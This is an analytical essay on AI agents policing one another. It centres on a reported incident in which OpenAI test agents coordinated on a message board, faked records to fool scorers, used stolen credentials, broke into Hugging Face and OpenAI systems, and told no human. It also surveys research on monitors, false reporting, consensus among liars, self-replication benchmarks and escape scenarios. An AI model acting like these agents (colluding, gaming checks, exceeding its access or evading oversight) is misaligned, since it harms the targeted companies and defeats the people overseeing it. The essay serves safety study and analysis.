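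Recruiters applied more pressure when they wanted an agent to risk failing its own task, for example by crashing its target program to see whether an easier one would load in its place. They looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets or were "poisoned", meaning they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to fail them for it. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

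This is some evidence against the idea that punishment would deter AIs from joining a renegade. Some of these agents thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose by helping. But many agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed none that took from the group without contributing. Threatening to end an agent's run would do little to deter it if it was willing to give up that run for the others.

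The agents also made rules for each other. They could claim ownership of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to another, so it announced a countdown and waited for objections. Another allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan and then went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who they were, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. These rules helped the agents work together but did little to protect anyone outside the group.

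### How many refused

Wijk and colleagues don't separately describe the 500 or so agents that used the board but didn't join the attack. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were active during it, more than 90% joined. At most 53 of the 533 stayed out, so about 450 of the 500 were outside this group. Agents that arrived during the attack usually joined quickly too. Most of the 450 had therefore probably stopped running before it began or arrived as it was ending, so it would be a mistake to count all 500 as objectors.

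Some agents refused to take part. The investigators describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. OpenAI quotes two others that declined because what they saw on the board was unethical or clearly hacking. It also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, which is the closest thing to policing in either account. OpenAI doesn't say how many did this or whether it worked.

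More often, an agent objected to one step and carried on with the rest. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), though it had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and the way into the servers. A different agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

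Other agents could also weaken an agent's objections. One agent paused because it had no authority to harm real systems, then continued when another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A different agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it."

None of the agents told a person. METR's investigators searched all the records for attempts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no way to reach anybody. Another agent noticed a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but addressed this to the message board.

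If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of telling someone, the chance that none would tell would have been about six in a million. So either the chance was much lower than 1% or the agents' decisions were not independent, as we would expect with so many copies of one model. This weakens Drexler's hope that a large conspiracy will fail because a single holdout can ruin it. But he was thinking of arrangements in which people design the communication channels. These agents had an easy way to reach each other and no obvious way to reach a person, so a holdout could do little except leave.

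The investigators may have missed some objections. They had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to review it. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators saw no sign that either reviewer was lying. Even so, this is a practical example of the leniency that Goel and colleagues found when models judged answers from models like themselves.

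### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and look for misconduct, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. When it later ran the monitors on records of the tests, it concluded that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also tested a model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. In early experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined.

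This is the best evidence in the incident for the optimists. The agents on the board had their own tasks, and reporting others wouldn't have helped them finish. A monitor's only task is to report problems, and it can alert staff directly. The result somewhat overstates how well monitors would do, though, because OpenAI improved them using what it had learned from this incident. The agents also wrote down their plans openly, which a renegade might not do if it expected a monitor to read its reasoning.

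### Agents that inherited a break-in

The agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they obtained a key that let them create administrator credentials for the service that hosted the message board. On 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found the key, and code for using it, in files the earlier agents had left behind. They made themselves administrators, then took control of a cluster of research computers. According to OpenAI, they could create new credentials whenever they needed to, so they didn't have to keep a program of their own running in the system. They also gained access to authentication tokens and directed internet traffic towards OpenAI's network in a way that may have exposed a small part of it.

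An OpenAI security alert flagged the activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it doesn't show whether any later agents objected.

The later agents only had to find the files. They didn't have to negotiate with the earlier agents or even run at the same time. A renegade could also help its successors by leaving files, without knowing those successors would exist. Even if a policing coalition stopped every running copy, the renegade's discoveries might remain.

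The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about this inheritance in an essay, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. In a summary from his podcast, three secret AI civilisations arose at OpenAI, each from the remains of the one before, and the third took over part of the company. The computer scientist Newport quotes and questions this summary in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*.

Several people objected to this language. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar would have preferred a style closer to that of an air-crash report, without phrases such as "giddy with excitement". Professor Ann Dooms accused OpenAI of encouraging people to see the agents as human, in an article that the Brussels university VUB published in translation.

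"Civilisation" does make the agents sound more organised than they were. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. But Patel was right that knowledge lasted longer than the agents that had gathered it, which is the essay's most important point for containment.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Rao describes a debate whose extremes are the view that the incident shows the beginnings of an independent machine civilisation and the view, held by security experts, that it was an ordinary failure involving a badly isolated test, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. Haldar is closer to the security experts and calls the incident more a problem of systems than of alignment.

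On the sceptical reading, these agents weren't renegades because they were doing what OpenAI had trained and told them to do, but much too persistently. OpenAI had asked them to hack something, given many of them impossible tasks and removed the usual safeguards. One commenter on Cotra's post about the investigation, which the Effective Altruism Forum republished from the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. METR's findings partly support this. At least 96 agents faked part of the record of their actions, but these were small tests of ways to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people.

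OpenAI's agents were outside human control for a while, since nobody in charge knew what they were doing. But staff could still shut them down, and did so once they understood what was happening. It is harder to judge whether the agents were pursuing their own ends. OpenAI wanted them to pass the test, but not to deceive the scorer or collect other people's credentials. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access that might help the group. The agents were clearly misaligned, but only partly renegade.

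The reply is that such coordination is dangerous whatever the motive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that people who worry about AI catastrophe usually imagine an agent with one hidden goal that it pursues everywhere. OpenAI's agents did serious harm with a goal that arose from their situation, and hundreds of them misbehaved together because they were so alike. Testing one agent at a time can't show what a large group will do. Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

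The reply is convincing on the question of policing, because Hugging Face had to deal with hundreds of cooperating attackers whatever their motives. But motive does affect what would have stopped them. An agent that only wants to pass a test might give up if it could get credit for reporting that the task was impossible. That option would give an AI with lasting ambitions of its own no reason to stop.

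The agents in Anthropic's incidents seem to have had a similar motive. The Decoder, citing METR, reported that the agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

An agent's beliefs can matter as much as its motives. Suppose testers told an AI that it was in a simulation, but a setup error connected it to the internet and it broke into a real company. Its mistake would be partly factual, so another AI might help by pointing out that the systems were real. That would have helped less at OpenAI, where many agents already knew they were attacking a real company without permission. The word "rogue" would fit the deceived AI even less well than it fits OpenAI's agents, though the difference might not matter to the company it broke into.

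### What one company's agents can show about a mixed population

The incident shows that a large number of AIs may do almost nothing to police each other if nobody gives them the job. It is much weaker evidence about a world with AIs from many companies. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so their behaviour is closer to one observation than to hundreds of independent ones. They had learned to collaborate in training, and they were all taking the same test, so a discovery by one could help the rest. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined in, but it came from the same company.

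The 1,200 agents weren't typical of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Most of those that found the board were stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for a way to cheat. An agent that gave up instead would probably never have seen the board or had the chance to object to it.

Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reported that OpenAI agents had earlier set up message boards on a German wiki when they weren't doing a cybersecurity task. These reports suggest that agents from several companies might communicate without permission, but not that agents from different companies would join the same attack.

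A group of models from several companies could behave better or worse. Models from another company might not understand the cryptic messages as easily, or might be more willing to refuse. But a refusal protects nobody outside the group unless the agent also warns someone or stops the others, and in most of the July refusals the agent did neither. Researchers could test this by putting such a mixed group in a similar situation, with a safe imitation of the outside world and a clear way to contact a person. They could also give some of the models the job of reporting misconduct, and see whether those models still reported it when hundreds of other agents were asking them to join in.

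## Whether AI agents can enforce rules on each other

A policing coalition would need some AIs assigned to report misconduct. It would also need somebody to act on the reports, agreement among the honest members on who the offender is, and a penalty the offender wants to avoid.

### When a penalty deters

The usual account of deterrence compares what an offender gains with what it can expect to lose. If G is the gain from an offence, F is the size of the penalty and p is the chance of having to pay it, the penalty deters when

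p × F > G.

Suppose an AI would gain 10 by stealing computing time, and would keep that gain even if other AIs caught it. A penalty of 30 would deter it only if the chance of getting caught were above one in three. If the other AIs also took back the gain, a chance above one in four would be enough.

This chance is the product of three others, because somebody has to notice the offence, report it and prove it. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the overall chance is only 34%.

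A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of getting caught, but nobody can take more from an agent than it has. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), a study of corruption among cooperating agents, uses a game that caps fines at the offender's remaining balance. A penalty may therefore do little to deter an AI that already expects its developer to delete it, or one that hopes to seize a country.

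The formula also assumes that the offender values what the penalty takes away. If the offender doesn't, F is zero for it, and even certain punishment won't deter it.

### Who would do the punishing?

An AI that acts against a renegade spends time and computing power, and may become the renegade's next target. The benefits go to everyone, so each AI has an incentive to leave the work to others.

Suppose a renegade will do 20 units of damage to every AI in a group unless at least one of them takes 8 units of damage to stop it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If all the AIs follow the same strategy, in equilibrium each expects to lose the same amount whether or not it acts. This happens when there is a 40% chance that none of the others will act, since 40% of 20 is 8. With two AIs, each acts 60% of the time, and there is a 16% chance that neither does. With 100 AIs, each acts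 less than 1% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to almost 40%. In this model, adding more AIs makes it less likely that any of them will stop the renegade.

Economists use public-goods games to study a similar problem. Each player receives some money and can keep it or put it into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. If there are ten players and the pot triples, every dollar a player puts in earns the group $3 but returns only 30 cents to that player. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing. Letting players fine each other can increase contributions, but if fining somebody costs money, players have a reason to leave the fining to others too.

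In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play such a game. In each round, an agent with 20 tokens chose between a group whose members could pay to punish each other and a group without punishment. Ng and Shen (2026) summarise the results in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Conventional models contributed at rates of 69% to 94%, while reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, contributed at 27% to 63%. Some of the reasoning models' reasoning explicitly favoured free-riding. These models were OpenAI's o1 and o3, which are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that better reasoning makes AIs more public-spirited.

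Punishment may also have less effect on AIs than on people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), giving agents the option of costly punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size, although it does among people. Human free-riders often retaliate against those who punish them, but the agents showed almost no sign of this. The punishment they received in one round had little relation to the punishment they gave in the next.

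Free-riding on enforcement should be easier to solve among AIs in one respect, because a government or company can assign some AIs to enforce the rules, and a well-behaved AI will do the job it is given. But whoever runs those AIs has to pay for them, so companies and countries may leave the expense to each other. Another solution is to give one member of the group the power to punish. In the game in *When Transparency Backfires*, a leader can fine everyone else and nobody can fine the leader. The others no longer have to volunteer to enforce the rules, but they depend on the leader's honesty.

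### Agents that use enforcement against their rivals

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) used three simulated environments to test what happens when AI agents can report each other for breaking rules.

- In the marketing environment, 16 to 64 agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of simulated users. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, banned deceptive claims.
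- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and simulated users chose the answer they preferred. The rules came from OpenAI's policies and banned harmful content and violations of privacy.
- In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake. The fish reproduced, but if the agents caught too many, the population could collapse. The rules required honest reporting and sustainable fishing.

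Half of the agents in each simulation were "good" and half were "bad". The researchers made some agents bad by training them on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing, chatbots or fishing. They instructed the other bad agents to win at all costs, and in some versions also hinted or said outright that these agents should misuse the reporting system.

At first, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the simulation. The bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, and many also filed false reports against their competitors. Those trained on bad advice and insecure code did this without any training or instruction to misuse reports. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

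In the fishing environment, the reports from these specially trained agents were mostly accurate. An agent that takes too many fish harms everyone else on the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. In the other two environments, an agent gains by removing any competitor, even one that has broken no rule. These results give some support to Brin's idea that rival AIs can hold each other to account, but only where the offence harms the rival. Even in the fishing environment, agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

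Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report before removing anyone. This helped, but a bad agent could keep filing false reports without penalty. Removing every agent whose report was rejected stopped this, but it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

Their sturdier design keeps a record of each agent's reliability and makes every additional false report count more heavily than the last. An agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reliability of

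(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how severely the system treats false reports. A new agent starts at 2/3. When it reports another agent, the system adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused, and checks the accused's conduct once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check.

Suppose k is 3 and an agent has filed four true reports and four false ones. Its reliability is 6/37, or 0.16, so it would take five reports from agents like this to start a check. If true and false reports counted equally, its reliability would be 0.55, and two reports would be enough. Under that rule, an agent could keep mixing true and false reports and remain fairly influential indefinitely, whereas growing penalties push its influence towards zero. But a false report never removes the agent that filed it, so an honest agent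 can survive a mistake.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by comparing the share of rule-breakers it removed with the share of innocent agents it removed. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better. The first three columns cover bad agents trained on bad advice and insecure code, and the last column adds all the versions with instructed agents.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in 12 tests |
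|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove any agent that another reports | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check reports and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Track reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Track reliability with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The last system came first or second in 11 of the 12 tests. But when the researchers explicitly told chatbot agents to misuse reports, it scored only 1.83, while removing false reporters scored 6.83. Removing false reporters did worse than chance against the specially trained chatbot agents, though. People who don't know what kind of bad agent they will face have good reason to prefer the last system, which had no disastrous result.

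These experiments suggest that selfish and even malicious agents can be useful informers if the system limits the influence of those that lie. They don't test whether agents could restrain an offender by force, because the researchers' software carried out every removal and the offender couldn't resist. A clever agent might also deceive the language model that checks reports, an attack Ye and Steinhardt did not study.

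### One agent with 54 sanctions

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied punishment in a simulated town of ten agents. All ran on a Grok model, because Grok agents had been especially violent in an earlier simulation by another company. The agents could talk, work and vote, among other things, and could commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and the town punished an offender as soon as somebody proved a report.

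One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to create conflict, including physical confrontations. In the study where punishment was most likely to work, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, but its behaviour didn't change, and it committed 233 of the 272 crimes. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the punished agent committed another crime, typically within about an hour of simulated time. Seven of the other eight sanctions came so close to the end of a run that the agent had little time to reoffend. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

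One possible explanation is that agents could expect to gain more from crime than they lost. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, which could raise an agent's wages, and a proven report took 210 points from the offender. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points when proof was certain and about 34 when it depended on witnesses. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, agents would have had to report at least 39% of crimes if proof was certain, or 79% if it depended on witnesses.

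But Anchor doesn't seem to have been making this calculation. In an earlier study, removing the benefits of influence did not clearly reduce crime. In its reasoning, Anchor also treated being reported as more of the conflict it had been told to create. The penalty did little or nothing to deter an agent with that goal, and might even have appealed to it.

The other nine agents may have responded to the threat of punishment. They committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. There were only five runs of each kind, so the difference could be partly chance. The researchers also told the agents how likely a report was to succeed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better proof from the effect of that message.

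Refusing harmful actions before they took effect worked much better. In this version of the town, every action had to pass through a shared digital record, and software refused any of the four crimes. It blocked 341 attempts over 18 runs, and no agent committed a crime. The rule didn't depend on changing Anchor's mind, so Anchor's motives made no difference. But the rule had to cover every kind of crime. In one run of a version that allowed a limited amount of intimidation, the agents used up the allowance and turned to punching. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compare their result with Ng and Shen's simulated market of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly punishment or a court.

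The final study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's only record. When that organisation was honest, its software prevented every crime. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. The innocent agents kept filing complaints despite the rejections, and nobody proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents.

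The same cheating had no effect when each organisation kept its own copy of the record and the other two had to approve an action before it could happen. This protects against a dishonest leader better than relying on agents to notice the dishonesty.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they were testing, which gives them an interest in the result, though they registered their predictions in advance and published every run. The agents had no means of attacking the system, and the rule covered only actions that software could recognise, so it wouldn't have stopped an agent from misleading another with an ordinary message. Outside a simulation, banks and cloud companies could refuse a renegade AI's requests in a similar way, but they couldn't block actions that never passed through their systems.

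### Agreeing on who the offender is

A policing coalition has to agree on which AI to act against, even though some members may be lying to protect the renegade or to frame an innocent AI. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine problem, after a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan despite the traitors among them.

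Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, are deciding whether to disconnect a suspect, and A gives the order. A tells B to disconnect the suspect, but C tells B that A said to leave it alone. B can't tell whether C is lying or A gave two different orders, so B has to obey A in case A is honest. C would reason the same way, so if A is the liar and gave them different orders, B will disconnect the suspect and C will leave it alone. No set of rules lets three members cope with one liar in every case.

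A fourth member solves the problem. The three that receive the order tell each other what A said, and each follows the majority. If A is honest and one of the recipients lies, the two honest recipients still see a majority for the true order. If A lies, the other three compare the same messages and reach the same decision.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, so a group of 100 can tolerate at most 33.

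The one-third limit applies only to unsigned messages. If every member signs its messages in a way nobody can forge, honest members can pass on A's contradictory orders as proof that A is lying. They can then agree however many liars there are. Computers can easily produce such signatures, so a well-organised coalition of AIs should usually be able to avoid the limit.

But a signature proves only who sent a message, not that the message is true. A renegade might steal another member's key, or join the coalition under 50 different names. If the members vote on the evidence, a fault shared by 60 copies of one model could produce a wrong majority in a group of 100, even if none of the copies intends to lie. And even if all the honest members agree, they may disconnect an innocent AI because the renegade planted evidence against it.

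Language models have performed poorly at reaching agreement by talking. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no stake in which number they chose. With no liars in the group, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 only 33.3%. Just telling agents that liars might be present lowered the better model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

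When the researchers added actual liars, the group usually ran out of time rather than agreeing on a bad number. That would be relatively safe if the group were deciding whether to punish an agent that might be innocent, but the delay could be all a renegade needed if it were copying itself to new machines in the meantime.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found that an old method can help honest agents agree when others lie. Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24, while two liars propose 0 and 50. Each honest agent ignores the two lowest and two highest numbers, which leaves 21, 22 and 23. With a filter like this, groups with 15 honest agents agreed almost every time. Without it, they often failed to agree, even when there were few enough liars for agreement to be possible in theory. The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated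 the number of liars. But the liars in these tests pushed towards the extremes, and Anand and Pappas point out that a subtler liar could evade the filter. There is also no obvious extreme to remove when agents are only deciding whether an AI is guilty.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system that doesn't rely on a leader, because several dishonest leaders in a row can keep a group from deciding anything. Some agents propose answers at the same time, and others score them independently. The system then combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of dishonest scorers. Scoring answers is closer to the judgement a policing coalition would have to make, since its members would have to compare explanations as well as numbers.

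The failures reported by Berdoz and by Anand and Pappas are weak evidence about today's best AIs, because the models tested were very small, with between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. More importantly, AIs can reach agreement by using ordinary software that follows the classic methods exactly, rather than by conversation, and use their own judgement only to assess the evidence.

### Borrowing from the law on cartels

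People have long experience of catching companies that secretly agree to fix prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) considers how the same methods might work on AIs.

| Remedy for people | Possible version for AIs | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | Reduce an AI's rewards, take away its tools or exclude it | Finding which AI is responsible, and stopping it from returning under a new identity |
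| Leniency for informers | Spare the first AI that exposes a conspiracy | False reports, retaliation, and AIs that conspire in order to collect rewards for confessing |
| Monitoring and audits | Record messages and actions, use overseer AIs and inspect at random | Telling a conspiracy from similar behaviour caused by similar training |

Leniency has worked well against human cartels. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion. MAN had revealed the cartel and paid nothing, avoiding a fine of about €1.2 billion.

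Leniency for AIs that report their partners might divide conspirators. Suppose each of two AIs gains 10 if their conspiracy stays secret and loses 30 if the other reports it, while an AI that reports receives immunity and a reward of 5. Keeping quiet is then better only if an AI thinks its partner is less than 12.5% likely to report. Leniency could work even if the authorities discovered nothing themselves. It would probably work less well on copies of one model, because each could be more confident that the other would make the same choice. It would also do little against a renegade acting alone.

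Some AIs respond strongly to penalties. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chica and colleagues trained pricing programs that learned to collude to keep prices high. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it almost disappeared once the penalty was large enough. But these programs learned by trial and error, and the penalties changed their behaviour directly as part of that training, whereas a legal penalty works only if the offender anticipates it and wants to avoid it. A developer can retrain an AI it controls in this way, but a policing coalition would have to capture a renegade before it could retrain it.

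Bans are also harder to enforce because AIs are easy to copy. If a platform bans an AI, the AI's owner might change it slightly and register it as a new one. The platform could require owners to post a large deposit or prove their identity, but a renegade AI might have no owner, or might use stolen documents.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) explains why fines and prison are especially hard to apply to AIs. An AI doesn't necessarily care about money or freedom. Developers could try to make it care, but an AI that wanted money for itself might put its own interests above its user's, and one that valued freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Punishment also doesn't prevent harm caused by incompetence, which Kolt thinks is often the problem with AI agents.

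This is in tension with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property so that they have something to lose. The two ideas are easier to reconcile if they apply to different kinds of AI. Giving a well-behaved AI a desire for money could create a conflict of interest. A misaligned AI that wants resources already has that conflict, so letting it own property gives it a reason to obey the law. But developers may not know which kind of AI they have.

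People can also punish the company responsible for an AI, since companies do care about money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical systems can show that an AI had permission to use a computer, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. It proposes registering AIs and linking each one to an identifiable person or organisation. This could give companies a strong reason to prevent escapes. It would have less effect after an escape, because fining a company doesn't change the incentives of an AI that no longer obeys it.

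Human supervisors are too slow to follow large numbers of AI agents, so other AIs would have to do most of the monitoring. Kolt warns that these monitors have the same weaknesses as the AIs they watch, and that people may take more risks because they trust the monitors. Random audits by people could catch a small share of the monitors' mistakes.

### Would more capable AIs respond differently?

Anchor ignored punishment partly because its instructions made conflict a goal. A more capable renegade with plans for the future might be easier to deter. Losing computing power or being switched off would interfere with most plans, so it would have a reason to avoid both even if nobody had designed it to care about either (an idea called instrumental convergence). It would also be better at working out how a penalty would affect its plans.

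But it would probably also be better at avoiding detection. If an offence is worth 10 to the offender and the chance of getting caught falls from 50% to 5%, the penalty needed to deter it rises from above 20 to above 200. A coalition would have to become much better at detecting offences just to keep the same deterrent effect.

Existing experiments give mixed evidence on how enforcement will change as AIs become more capable. Reasoning models contributed less than conventional ones in the public-goods game. In Ye and Steinhardt's study, bad agents made more false reports where these were more useful, which suggests some strategic understanding. The amount of competition made no significant difference to how often they lied, but the researchers suggest this may be because the models weren't sophisticated enough to adjust. Stronger AIs might save false accusations for when they would do the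 most damage.

Training has sometimes changed models' behaviour greatly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that recreated the situation in which one of the company's models had misbehaved during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The original model began the attack 83% of the time, and newer models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. If a developer can make violations this much rarer, other AIs have less to police, although the study can't show how the models would behave in different situations.

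It is also unclear how seriously agents take punishment in a simulation. Anchor was playing a part in an imaginary town, and losing influence there had no effect outside it. An AI might be much more careful if it thought a real company would shut it down, or much more determined if it thought it could escape for good.

Controls that don't depend on an AI's motives should carry over better to superintelligence. A superintelligence can't forge a sound digital signature just by wanting to, and software that blocks money transfers will block them regardless of what the AI intends. But a superintelligence would be much more likely than a weaker AI to find a flaw in the software, steal a key or persuade somebody to approve the transfer. And a renegade running on its own computers wouldn't need anyone's approval to keep thinking, planning and copying itself.

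## Finding and shutting down a renegade that has escaped

To stop a renegade that runs on its own computers, people and their AIs first have to find those computers. Nobody has yet had to do this, because full escape remains hypothetical, so the evidence comes from tests of AI models, emergency exercises and how companies deal with AIs on company machines.

### What an escaped AI needs to last

An escaped AI needs computers powerful enough to run it, and money or stolen access to obtain them. It also needs copies in case defenders find some, and time before anybody notices. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes AIs that acquire money and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut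 down a hidden network of such AIs. METR still gave low priority to a specific test for this threat and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances.

The need for hardware may be a renegade's greatest weakness. If a model's weights took up 5 terabytes, it would need about eight servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, just to hold them in fast memory. Some researchers think it would be easier to stop a renegade from paying for computing power than to stop the crimes that earned it the money. Others reply that so many legitimate customers rent servers like these that checking them all would be difficult. The defenders' position might improve over time if governments control the newest chips more carefully, because a renegade limited to old chips would fall further behind.

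Some renegades might not need to run a model themselves. An agent's instructions and memories could spread while it used a commercial model through an ordinary customer account. This kind of renegade would be easier to stop, because the company selling access could close the account if it could tell the renegade apart from other customers. It would become harder to stop if it switched to a model that anyone can download.

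A renegade could also survive without being very dangerous. One with roughly human abilities might last for years on badly managed computers and never come close to taking over a country. Defenders could reasonably settle for keeping it small, but they would have to monitor it in case it obtained a better model.

### How many of these steps AIs can already take

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025), using 20 groups of tasks that covered obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was given ten attempts at each task and had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, or nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity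 checks and to set up copies that would last.

These scores make the models look closer to escape than they were. A model passed a task if any of its ten attempts worked, so a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half the time. Outside a test, one of the failed attempts might alert somebody. On the other hand, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

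METR has since studied agents that AI companies use internally. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that by February and March 2026 these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that it would probably fail if people actively investigated it or tried to shut it down. The motive could be to succeed at a task rather than to gain freedom. As 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains, developers train models to try very aggressively to convince people that they have solved a problem, so an agent might take extra computing power because it would help with the task.

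The July break-in was consistent with METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's staff could still shut the agents down once they understood what was happening. So it seems to have been easier for the AIs of early 2026 to start operating without permission than to survive a determined search.

### Noticing the escape and identifying the AI

A search can begin only after somebody notices a problem. In its *Q&A* on warning shots, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to develop gradually at first, without a dramatic blackout to signal it. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* provides a scale for judging how far loss of control has progressed. Level 2 covers isolated incidents, and Level 3 a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few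 ways to contain the AI remain.

A scale like this is useful for comparing known incidents. A renegade that hid well would produce few of these, so the level could stay low until it was nearly too late to stop it. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a problem, and that there is no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. It adds that openly available models are harder to monitor, because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

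Well-behaved AIs could help most at this stage by reading far more records of computer activity than people can. A system's owner can normally authorise this alone. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that use them and individual users to secure the systems they control. It said AI could help defenders detect intrusions and respond to attacks at a previously impossible scale. But OpenAI expects this advantage to be brief, since attackers will get similar tools.

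Next, investigators have to work out who or what is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president on a global cyberattack, at first without knowing who was behind it. About a week later in game time, RAND told them that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, with no known motives. Participants needed to know who was responsible before they could decide how to deal with other countries.

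Blaming the wrong culprit could be disastrous. If a government blamed a rival state for a renegade's attack, it might retaliate against a country whose help it needed. AIs could compare the attacker's behaviour with that of known models, and developers could check whether one of their own systems was responsible. Developers have the best records but also a reason to protect their reputations, so other governments might want an independent investigation. Police and intelligence agencies would normally determine officially who was responsible, and their governments would decide how to respond.

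### Finding nearly every copy is not enough

Once investigators have identified the AI, they have to find its copies. If there are 1,000 copies and each has a 99% chance of being found, investigators will miss about ten, and their chance of finding every copy is about one in 23,000. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, they would need about a 99.99% chance of finding each one. If ten copies survived and their number doubled every week, there would be 1,000 again in less than seven weeks.

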